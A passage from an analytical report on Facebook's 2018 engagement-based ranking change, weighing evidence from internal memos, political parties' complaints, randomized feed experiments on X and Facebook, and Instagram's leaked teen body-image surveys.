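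The weights explain much of that post's success. If all the comments were long enough to be "significant", 16,000 of them earned as many points as 480,000 likes from equally close users. An animal article that people enjoyed and liked but didn't comment on would earn far fewer points.

Peretti had a commercial reason to complain. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13 percent in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, according to the data firm Comscore, while the conservative site Breitbart lost 46 percent and the local forum site Topix 53 percent. Publishers with such losses would have objected to almost any new ranking. But Peretti was complaining about one of BuzzFeed's own hits, and his admission that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform" reflected badly on the company. He relied on BuzzFeed's own numbers and on how other publishers' posts seemed to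 be doing, so he could see what drew responses but not how the ranking had affected each post.

The company's data scientists took him seriously. His email may have prompted the November memo, which began with links to his site. In another memo that cited his complaints, a team wrote that Facebook's approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". One member of the team later called this "an increasing liability".

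### What political parties learned

Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from politicians when they visited the European Union before the 2019 European Parliament elections, and two of them described these in an April 2019 report. Parties in several countries told the researchers that the 2018 change had altered politics "for the worse". The parties said that engagement with positive posts and policy posts had fallen dramatically, and that they felt they had to publish far more negative material than before. Some said they had shifted their policy positions to ones that did better on the platform.

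The report's best-known figure comes from a Polish party, whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80 percent negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

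All of these accounts are self-reported by people who wanted reach. The Polish figure is a team's estimate of its own output, and the report did not name the party. A party that campaigns negatively also has a motive to blame an algorithm for it. The 2018 change reduced the reach of public pages in general, which could explain the fall in engagement with policy posts even if the ranking did not favor anger. Supporting the parties' account would require evidence that negative posts had done better relative to positive ones, and that parties had then posted more of them.

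Sotrender, a Polish social media analytics firm, analyzed public data on the major parties' posts for the Washington Post. Its co-founder Dominik Batorski had met the Facebook team in Warsaw. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to get many shares, while earlier a mix of positive and negative posts had done well. This fits the parties' claim that the new ranking rewarded negative posts. The data fit less well with their claim that they became more negative in response. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, well before the new ranking. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and Batorski pointed out that much of the fighting took place elsewhere. For instance, Law and Justice's main account did not carry its campaigns' attacks on "LGBT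 ideology".

Other Polish campaigners described the same incentive. Anna Sikora, who ran social media for the left-wing party Razem and had not met the Facebook researchers, said "Facebook wants blood". She said a post quoting an opponent's stupid remark would reach many people, but without such material most of Razem's own voters would never see its posts. Tomasz Grabarczyk of the far-right Confederation called the ranking a "hate algorithm" but had no complaint about it, since his party was good at emotional messages. Confederation had 664,000 followers, more than any other Polish party, but only 11 seats in parliament. He credited Facebook with about 70 percent of the party's success. His testimony is unusual because he had nothing to gain from a change to the ranking. However, Confederation was founded in late 2018, so it cannot compare its results with those under the old ranking. It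 also had younger and keener supporters than most of its rivals, which would help it under any ranking that counts responses.

In one week of 2020, the 14 most popular posts by Polish parties all came from Confederation. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokeswoman, objected that ranking posts by reactions and comments does not show what people see, because engagement differs from reach. She was right, and her objection also applies to Sotrender's analysis. But Facebook did not share its reach figures, so outsiders had to use engagement.

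Figures from other countries are just as hard to attribute to the ranking change. In Spain, the digital risk firm Constella Intelligence found that the share of insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43 percent over 15 months. But that period began before the ranking changed, during the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017, and a constitutional crisis would have made people angrier anyway.

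A study of local party pages in the United States offers a better comparison because it covers both Facebook and Twitter. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that engagement with local Republican pages rose sharply on Facebook by the fall of 2018 but not on Twitter. The researchers thought ranking changes might have doubled the shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more. Meta called this "implausible" and attributed the trend to a divisive election cycle. An election should have affected both networks, but their users differ and the researchers could not see the algorithm. A rise in shares also doesn't show that the posts had become angrier.

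Politicians' impressions can be very inaccurate. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative and pro-Trump video. He had noticed political videos doing worse as early as mid-2017, months before MSI existed. He and other senior Republicans complained to Facebook in June 2018, though engagement with local Republican pages rose that year.

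Backstrom's point that people will exploit any optimisation is generally true, and it fits what the parties described. People would also have found ways to exploit a ranking that rewarded long reading times. But a party that attacks its opponents to get comments is not cheating in the way that a spammer is, because it supplies what the score rewards. If the attack breaks no rule, an integrity team that looks for bad posts has nothing to remove, and the incentive to post more attacks remains.

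Facebook's staff were divided over whether to act on this kind of evidence. They discussed a 2021 study that found extreme parties drew relatively more emotional reactions, both anger and love. One employee was uncomfortable treating some parties as less worthy of distribution because of their place on the political spectrum, and noted that all the parties in the analysis were legal. Another agreed that the company should not judge parties but thought it should question "what kinds of messages are being amplified by virtue of our algorithmic choices". The first employee's worry is serious, because a penalty on angry posts would hurt some parties more than others. But the 2018 weights had also favoured some parties over others, without anyone at Facebook deciding that they should.

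### The company's public defence

When the Wall Street Journal reported these findings in September 2021, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* includes a longer statement in which the company repeated its argument about wellbeing. In a memo to staff, Facebook added that polarisation had fallen in several countries where many people use social media, which would be surprising if Facebook were its main cause.

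These are reasonable arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of political division. The employees had claimed only that the score rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and parties were responding to the reward. That can be true both in a country where polarisation is falling for other reasons and in one where it began to rise in the 1980s. The staff memo also argued that Facebook had cut the prevalence of hate speech to about 0.05 percent, but most of what Peretti and the parties complained about broke no rule and so did not count towards that figure.

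In October 2021, Zuckerberg replied that it was "deeply illogical" to argue that Facebook deliberately pushes content that makes people angry for profit, because advertisers do not want their ads beside it. The findings described here do not depend on Facebook having that motive, since weights chosen only to encourage conversation would reward the same posts.

Facebook eventually moved closer to its critics on how to rank political posts. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom explained that the downsides of relying on engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

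## Does engagement ranking cause division? The outside experiments

The claim that engagement-based ranking divides people has two parts. The ranking must show Maya more hostile posts than another method would, and those posts must change how she feels about people on the other side. Facebook's staff wrote much more about the first part than the second, because they mostly studied posts. Outside researchers have run experiments on both. They usually measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other party's. Researchers often ask people to rate each group on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

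### What the ranking adds to a feed

The most careful test of the first part concerns Twitter. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking chose for each user, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, which were shown in random order. The team had registered its hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so it could not select favorable outcomes afterwards.

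The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest-first tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 percent of the newest-first tweets. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, users felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

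Asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the newest tweets (by 0.06), but rated the ranked political tweets lower than the newest political tweets (by 0.18). Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the ranked feed. For politics, the feed people spent more time on was therefore not the one whose tweets they said they preferred. Zuckerberg had described a similar mismatch for borderline posts on Facebook in 2018. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of the feeds of 715 American users, calls engagement at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

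Ranking by what users say they want would also have a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's tweets this way, anger and hostility fell, but hostility fell mainly because the new order dropped attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to re-sort, half of which Twitter's ranking had picked, so a platform with thousands of candidates might do better.

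A newest-first list is also an imperfect baseline, because the ranking influences whom people follow by affecting which accounts they see. If it has already led a user to follow angrier accounts, the comparison understates the ranking's effect.

The evidence from Facebook is more mixed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. On Facebook, these users saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs, so the ranking had been amplifying such content. They also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so the ranking had also been holding back some of what its critics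 accuse it of promoting. One possible reason is that switching to a chronological feed removes Facebook's demotions of false content as well as the points its ranking gives for comments.

### A loop between readers and rankings

An audit captures a ranking at one moment, but much of the worry about the 2018 score concerns what happens over time, as people respond to a ranking and the ranking adjusts to their responses. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site to study that loop, described in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They cite Facebook's 2018 change as a real case that increased both the reward for active engagement and personalisation.

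On their site, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each have a list of articles sorted by popularity. When someone clicks on article *n*, its popularity in group *g* rises by

$$\Delta p_n^g=(1+\eta h)(1-\lambda d)$$

Here *h* is 1 if the reader says they would also like or share the article, and 0 otherwise. *d* is 1 if the reader belongs to a different group from *g*, and 0 otherwise. *η* is the reward for a like or share, and *λ* sets how much the ranking ignores other groups. When *η* and *λ* are both zero, everyone sees the same list and every click adds one point.

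The researchers first showed randomly ordered lists to 432 Americans to see how people behave without the loop. Readers preferred articles from their own side, and were about 9 percent more likely to click on an article for each place higher it appeared. About half of the people with extreme views liked or shared what they had clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 percent of moderates and centrists.

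That last difference gives extreme readers extra influence. The team set *η* to 100 in its second experiment. At that value, 100 clicks from far-left readers add about 5,100 points to articles on the left's list, while 100 clicks from moderate readers add 3,600 if 35 of those readers like or share.

In the second experiment, 1,534 people used article lists whose ranking changed with other participants' clicks. Under full personalisation and the large reward, clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side were about 20 percent higher than under the neutral ranking, largely replacing clicks on centrist news. The experiment changed both settings together, so its results cannot separate their effects. In the team's simulations, personalisation pushed the two audiences apart more than the reward did.

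These results support the mechanism but give little idea of how strong it is on Facebook. Every participant had to click on one of ten articles about the same political event, while Maya can scroll past politics to the family photo. The researchers ran only three sequences for each topic and setting. They also measured what people chose to read, so the results don't show whether anyone's opinions changed.

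### Attitudes in the 2020 election

In the three-month study by Guess and colleagues, people with the chronological feed used the platforms much less and saw noticeably different posts. Their affective polarisation, positions on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which is close to a test of what integrity staff had warned about in their memos on reshares. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the large experiments that found no effect on political attitudes, along with one that showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. Removing reshares lowered people's knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations, so reshares had evidently been carrying real news as well as the harmful posts described in the memos.

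In *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a podcast episode with Guess, Grossmann (2023) presented the results as evidence that such claims are overblown. The results are strong evidence against one version of the claim, that a few months of ranked posts noticeably change an adult's political feelings. How much more they rule out depends on how small an effect the experiments could have detected.

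Tom Cunningham's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, published by the Integrity Institute, compares the experiments' effects with the long-term growth of polarisation. The effects on affective polarisation were smaller than 0.03 standard deviations, measured on average about six weeks into the change. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over some 40 years, or a little under 0.03 a year. The experiments could therefore have missed an effect as large as a typical year's growth, although the two scales may not be strictly comparable. Small effects could add up to a large one over a decade of use, but nobody has shown that they do. Cunningham concluded that the experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to American polarisation. He also thought that other evidence made a large contribution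 doubtful, partly because polarisation had been rising for about 20 years before social media appeared.

The amount of political content in the feed also limited what the experiments could find. About 14 percent of what the control group saw on Facebook was political and about 3 percent was uncivil, so even a large cut in uncivil posts would have removed only a few posts in every hundred. The chronological feed reduced incivility but added political posts, and those changes could have had opposite effects on people's feelings.

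D'Ignazi and colleagues note that the experiments started a debate about "context and validity". According to Facebook's own record, the company had already dropped the points for angry reactions and downstream MSI for civic and health posts by the time the experiments began in late September 2020. The control group's feed was therefore probably milder than the 2018 ranking that Peretti and the Polish parties had complained about. Because the experiments compared a chronological feed with the revised ranking, they may understate the effects of the 2018 version. They cannot show by how much, since no group still had the 2018 weights.

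### Newer experiments on X

Since 2024, researchers have learned to change people's feeds without a platform's help. A browser extension intercepts the feed, a language model classifies the posts, and the extension reorders them before the user sees them. This lets researchers move hostile posts while leaving the rest of the feed mostly unchanged.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to alter people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter. *Science* published the study in 2025. The model flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as social distrust or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The experiment involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. After three days with their normal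 feeds, some participants had flagged posts moved far down for a week, some had extra ones inserted, and the rest kept their normal feeds.

Moving the hostile posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91 percent and left participants 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group. In the other experiment, adding hostile posts raised exposure by 23 percent and left participants 2.48 degrees colder than their control group. Both effects are only just distinguishable from zero, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees of warming and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees of cooling. But the experiments were separate, and opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, as they should if hostile posts affect feelings. While people were scrolling, anger also fell with less exposure and rose with more, by about 5 points out of 100, but the difference had disappeared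 by the final survey.

This is good evidence for the second part of the claim, at least over a week, but weaker evidence about engagement-based ranking. In an exploratory analysis, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A ranking that favours engagement would then promote hostile posts mostly because it promotes political posts. Moving the hostile posts also did not significantly change how often people reposted or liked posts, or how long they stayed.

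In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active X users to the platform's own ranked feed or its chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 Americans took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Some had been using the chronological feed before the study and others the ranked one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the ranking on and turning it off.

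Switching the ranked feed on increased engagement and moved opinions to the right. People became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or, as *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) also notes, their affective polarisation. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

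This asymmetry makes the 2020 Facebook experiment less reassuring. Its participants started on the default ranked feed, so it tested only the effect of switching ranking off. On X, switching ranking off also had almost no effect, even though switching it on had changed people's views. Years of ranked feeds may have influenced which pages and groups Facebook users followed before the study began, and a chronological feed would still show posts from them. But this argument does not extend easily to hostility between parties, which did not change on X when ranking was switched on or off.

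In the longest of these experiments, Stray and colleagues changed feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants either kept the normal rankings or got one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted constructive posts or one that added news from credible outlets. Across all five, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, because people grew warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. Empathy, well-being and support for political violence did not change detectably, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

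The 2020 experiments could not have detected an effect that small, so the two sets of results do not conflict. Two alternatives had significant effects on their own, one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic or outraged ones (0.042) and one that added news (0.044). Promoting constructive posts without demoting toxic or outraged ones did not have a significant effect, although the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Each participant's three feeds changed together, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from Facebook.

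Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X. Facebook's ranking was apparently already good at keeping people on the site, so changing it reduced the time they spent there, while a less hostile feed could still increase time on X.

### When everyone's ranking changes

Like Facebook's own A/B tests, these field experiments changed too few feeds to affect what publishers and parties post. The missing part can be written down exactly. Let *Y(z, q)* be a user's hostility to the other party when that user's own feed has ranking *z* and everyone else's has ranking *q*, where 1 stands for engagement-based ranking and 0 for an alternative. An experiment on a small group estimates

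$$Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)$$

because people outside the group keep the engagement-based ranking throughout. The effect of having that ranking for everyone, compared with having it for no one, is

$$Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)=\big[Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)\big]+\big[Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)\big]$$

The second bracket is the effect of other people's ranked feeds on someone whose own feed is chronological. If researchers move Maya to a chronological feed, the local newspaper still writes its headlines to start arguments among its other readers, and she sees those headlines too. Her relatives may still come to dinner angry about the school. The first bracket could be zero while the second was large, and a three-month experiment would produce the same null results as if both were zero.

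Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 experiments, and Stray and colleagues make it about their own. Stray's team expects that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation by more than they measured, because creators would adapt and because less polarised users share less polarising posts. The prediction is reasonable, but they could not test it.

An effect that an experiment cannot detect may not exist. The second bracket could be close to zero if parties would attack each other just as much anyway, for television and their own activists. Civic Platform, for example, had turned negative before the new ranking. The bracket could even be negative if hostile posts drove moderate users away from politics on Facebook, so that they heard less of it. The parties' and publishers' own accounts suggest that the ranking changed what they posted, but do not show that readers came to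 dislike each other more.

Simulation can estimate some effects that field experiments cannot. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, a simulated chronological feed lowers users' average engagement but spreads it more evenly over the accounts they already follow. That would change who gains from posting, but a simulation has to assume what people would then decide to write. A direct test would give whole countries or regions different rankings and compare what publishers there produce. Facebook's holdout for the 2018 ranking cannot replace such a test, because the people in it followed the same publishers as everyone else.

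### From X to Facebook

Some of the findings from X probably hold for Facebook. Both companies ranked posts by predicted reactions, replies and reshares. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about political opponents draw more engagement on both platforms, though its data were correlational and could not show what the algorithms added. The effect of reading a hostile post should also depend more on the post and the reader than on the site. The warming and cooling that Piccardi and colleagues measured would then occur on Facebook too, among people who see as many such posts.

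Most Facebook users probably see fewer hostile posts than the participants in Piccardi's study, which screened out people who saw little politics. About a third of the posts in that study were political, and about a tenth of all posts were hostile by the team's definition. In the 2020 Facebook control group, political content made up 14 percent of the feed, which leaves less hostile content to remove. Facebook also gives extra weight to friends and family, so a hostile post there may come from a relative instead of a stranger. That could make the post hurt less or more, and none of these experiments tested which.

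The rightward shift in Gauthier's study is not evidence of a similar shift on Facebook, because it depended on which posts X's ranking promoted in 2023 and which activists were there to follow. Such results may not last even on the same platform. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, by Bouchaud and colleagues (2023), found that Twitter's ranking gave far-left participants about 22 percent more exposure to the far-left accounts they followed, although with only 51 such participants the true figure could be from 5 to 43 percent.

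The experiments on attitudes also provide limited evidence about the 2018 change outside the United States, because they all used American participants and most measured how Democrats and Republicans feel about each other. The parties that complained to Facebook's researchers in 2019 compete in countries with different party systems and media.

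## Harm to teenagers: what the Instagram research measured

The experiments on political feeds assigned people at random, so they could show what a change of feed caused. Most of the leaked research on teenagers consisted of surveys and interviews, which could not establish cause. It was also about Instagram, so it cannot show whether the 2018 change to Facebook's News Feed, which ranked posts by meaningful social interactions, harmed anyone.

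About 22 million American teenagers logged on to Instagram each day, compared with five million on Facebook, according to *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021).

Much of the dispute over this research comes from confusing different claims. Suppose Nora, who is 15, tells a survey that Instagram makes her feel worse about her body. She is giving her own view of the cause, and she may be right, but she can't know how she would have felt without the app. If researchers instead find that heavy users are unhappier than light users, the app could be making them unhappy, or unhappy teenagers could be spending more time on it. To find out, researchers could choose at random which teenagers stop using Instagram for a month. If those teenagers end up happier than the others, the difference is probably due to stopping, or to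 knowing that they had stopped.

### "One in three teen girls"

The best-known sentence in the leaked research is a slide title from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Wells and colleagues also quoted a March 2020 presentation, according to which Instagram made 32 percent of teen girls feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. Both figures probably come from one survey, "Hard Life Moments", which Facebook's researchers shared internally in November 2019. Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* (2021), which reproduces the slides, lists 22,410 respondents in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Turkey and the United States.

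Facebook published the slides two weeks after the Wall Street Journal's article, with a comment on each one. The comments in *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* describe the survey. Respondents, aged from 13 to over 65, answered yes or no to whether they had gone through each of six hard experiences in the past 30 days, on or off Instagram. The software picked the six at random from a longer list. People who said yes to at least one then answered follow-up questions about one of those, including whether Instagram had made it a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had had no impact. The researchers merged the two "better" answers and the two "worse" answers.

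So the "one in three" are girls who had already reported a body-image problem. To get the share of all teen girls in the survey who would say that Instagram worsened such a problem, one has to multiply by the share who had it:

$$\Pr(\text{problem and worse})=\Pr(\text{problem})\times\Pr(\text{worse}\mid\text{problem})$$

If 40 percent of the girls had a body-image problem, for example, the share of all the girls would be 0.40 × 0.325, or 13 percent, about one in eight. If 60 percent had one, the share would be nearly one in five. Both shares are below one in three, though either would be a large number of girls.

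Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, made this correction for the company in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. She also published more of the answers, and the table gives them for teenage girls who reported each problem. She did not state the "worse" figures in the last two rows, which are 100 minus the percentages for the other answers.

| Problem in the past month | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
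|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

Raychoudhury's main point was that for 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, all except body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Among boys, this was true of all 12. The researchers had been open about this with their colleagues, titling the slide just before the famous one "Instagram is more likely to make things better than worse".

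The company's other objection was to the size of the sample. Fewer than 150 teen girls, spread over six countries, answered the questions about body image. Even if exactly 150 had answered and they had been a random sample, the 95 percent margin of error on 32.5 percent would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.325\times 0.675}{150}}\approx 0.075$$

which gives a range from 25 to 40 percent. The gap between "worse" and "better" is even less certain. It is 10.5 points, with a margin of nearly 12, so chance alone could have put body image on the wrong side of the line. The real uncertainty is larger, because the survey was not a random sample of Instagram's users and the researchers did not adjust for who chose to answer.

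These faults weaken the evidence that Instagram helped teenagers as well as the evidence that it harmed them. Raychoudhury wrote that the research "did not measure causal relationships", and in its annotations Facebook called the causal wording in the researchers' titles "myopic". Yet she also wrote that the slide "shows that Instagram helps many teens who are struggling". The girls' answers cannot establish that Instagram eased their loneliness if they cannot establish that Instagram worsened it. Facebook was entitled to reject the causal reading, but it then had to reject it for the 11 favourable results as well as the unfavourable one.

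The screening questions also leave some people out. If Instagram helped Nora so much that she no longer had a body-image problem, she would answer no to the first question, and the survey would not record the help. A girl whose unhappiness took another form, such as trouble sleeping, might not connect it with Instagram. It is hard to say which omission is larger.

Nor does it settle much that more teenagers report help than harm. With invented numbers, suppose that Instagram makes one teenager in ten much unhappier, by half a standard deviation, and the other nine slightly happier, by 0.05. The average effect is then

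$$0.1\times(-0.5)+0.9\times 0.05=-0.005$$

or almost nothing, although a tenth of the users are considerably worse off. Facebook's own research fits such a pattern better than it fits uniform harm. Wells and colleagues reported its conclusion that for most teenagers the effects of comparing themselves with others were manageable, and could be outweighed by the fun of the app. Adam Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, told them that some of the problems "aren't necessarily widespread, but their impact on people may be huge".

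### Thoughts that "started on Instagram"

The most alarming figures came from another study, the October 2019 "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive," which combined interviews with 40 teenagers and an online survey in the United States and Britain. Wells and colleagues reported that among teens with suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of British users and 6 percent of American users traced the desire to kill themselves to Instagram.

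Survey respondents first answered the question, "In the past month, have you felt or experienced any of the following?" They could tick any number of items from a list that included feeling lonely, feeling unattractive and "Feeling like you wanted to kill yourself". Those who ticked an item were then asked whether any of these feelings had started on Instagram.

In its comments on the slides, Facebook explained that the chart showing 6 and 13 percent left out everyone who had had one of the problems but said that none had started on Instagram. The company estimated that this alone roughly doubled the percentages. In a hypothetical group of 100 teenagers with suicidal thoughts, if 5 traced those thoughts to Instagram and 50 others said none of their problems began there, the chart would leave out the 50 and show 10 percent instead of 5. If the percentages for suicidal thoughts were in fact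 doubled, about 3 percent of the American teenagers with such thoughts, and 6 or 7 percent of the British ones, traced them to Instagram.

In all, 16 respondents said they had had suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram. Facebook called this "about 1%" of everyone who took the survey. By Raychoudhury's count of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers, it is

$$\frac{16}{1296+1309}\approx 0.006$$

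or 0.6 percent. Digital Wellbeing gives a slightly smaller sample of 2,503, which makes little difference.

The 16 answers show that such teenagers exist. Raychoudhury did not dispute this, and wrote that "even one person who feels this started on Instagram is one too many". But 16 answers from an unrepresentative sample are too few to project onto a country, as Facebook itself pointed out. If 0.6 percent of Instagram's 22 million daily American teenage users had answered the same way, that would be more than 130,000 teenagers, but this figure is not a reliable estimate.

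Other figures in the news coverage probably have the same problem. Wells and colleagues reported that more than 40 percent of users who felt unattractive said the feeling began on Instagram, as did about a quarter of those who felt "not good enough". If these figures came from the same chart, as its title suggests, the shares among all teenagers with those feelings would be closer to 20 and 12 percent.

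Facebook also presented some of its figures favorably. Raychoudhury wrote that teenagers were "roughly 3 times" more likely to say Instagram made them feel better about their lives than worse. Her footnote gives the American counts as 346 for better and 137 for worse, a ratio of about 2.5.

On a slide about the interviews, the researchers wrote, "Teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression," adding that teenagers said so unprompted and in every group. The 40 participants had all reported struggling with their mood, self-esteem, bodies or something similar, so their views don't show how common the belief is. The interviewers' script also asked how social media might make someone's mental health worse, which makes "unprompted" a little hard to accept, though some participants may have blamed Instagram before they heard that question. Interviews like these are more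 useful for learning how an experience unfolds. One girl told the researchers that Instagram made her feel too big and not pretty enough, "even though I know I am skinny", a contradiction that a survey asking only whether she felt better or worse would have missed.

The deep dive also found that teenagers who were dissatisfied with their lives were more likely to say that Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook commented that these teenagers also gave gloomier answers about other parts of their lives, so unhappiness may affect how people judge the app. That is plausible, but Instagram may also be particularly bad for people who are already unhappy. Angela Guarda, who directs the eating-disorders program at Johns Hopkins Hospital, told Wells and colleagues that she thought social media could escalate a problem in people who were already vulnerable. She estimated that it played a role in the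 disorders of about half her patients.

Meta has since cited the treatment of these slides as a reason to keep research private. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior data analyst told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that the leak had shown him how user research would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" by outsiders. The 6 and 13 percent figures partly support him, because readers could not tell whom the chart left out. But two senators had asked for the research in August 2021, before any article appeared, and Facebook had refused, calling it proprietary. It could have sent them the slides with the explanations it published at the end of September.

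### Larger surveys and the comparison problem

Later research used larger samples than the 2019 studies. "Appearance-based Social Comparison on Instagram", a document from February 2021, reports on a survey of 50,590 users in ten countries, including India, Japan, Brazil and the United States. "Social comparison" means judging oneself against other people's looks, wealth or success. Wells and colleagues report that in the large surveys of 2021, Facebook matched people's answers with its records of how long they had spent on Instagram and what they had seen there.

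With 50,000 answers, chance error almost disappears from the overall results. Matching the answers to usage records also addresses Mosseri's objection to outside studies, that people are bad at estimating their own time online. But the larger sample does not show that a correlation is causal. Nora might feel bad because she saw a hundred photos of fitness models, or she might have sought them out because she already felt bad. Instagram's algorithm makes this harder to untangle because it shows her more of what she looks at. Lindsay Dubin, a 19-year-old whom Wells and colleagues interviewed, searched for some workouts and then found her Explore page, which recommends posts from strangers, full of weight-loss advice and pictures of "ideal" bodies.

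The researchers thought the problem was worse on Instagram than on its rivals. In a March 2020 study of body image, they wrote that TikTok was about performance and that Snapchat's jokey filters "keep the focus on the face", while Instagram concentrated on bodies and lifestyles. They also thought Instagram's features made each other worse. *Research on Instagram and Teens*, a summary by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, lists three that the researchers named: the habit of posting only one's best moments, the pressure to look perfect, and a "spiral" between the feed, other people's profiles and Explore.

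This is the closest the research on teenagers comes to ranking. If Explore leads a girl from one exercise video to a page of diet tips, an algorithm that follows her attention is part of the cause. But the surveys covered Instagram as a whole, including filters, friends' photos and messages, so they could not isolate the algorithm's share. That would have required an A/B test of Explore, with both groups answering the same questions about body image. Instagram was able to run similar tests, and measured users' well-being when it tried hiding like counts.

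### Counting posts and counting people

Facebook's public safety figures suggest a much milder problem than these surveys do. Meta put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at about 0.02 percent of content views, while about 70 percent of teenagers in the deep dive's survey said they had seen Instagram posts or stories related to mental health issues. The two numbers do not contradict each other, because they cover different topics and apps. The first is also a share of views and the second a share of teenagers, so they would be far apart even for the same topic on the same app.

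Prevalence counts views, and a survey counts people. Someone who sees thousands of posts can run into something rare quite often. If a fraction *p* of views go to violating posts, and a user sees *n* posts in a week, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

provided that such posts are spread evenly. A user who looks at 300 posts a day sees 2,100 in a week. With *p* at 0.0002, the chance of seeing at least one violating post is about 34 percent. A company could truthfully report that only two views in 10,000 broke its rules, while a third of its users truthfully reported having seen something that did.

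In practice the posts are spread unevenly. If an algorithm keeps showing them to the people who linger on them, fewer users see any, but those users see many. A prevalence of 0.02 percent could mean that almost everyone sees a little or that a small group sees a great deal, and the second is probably much worse for a vulnerable teenager.

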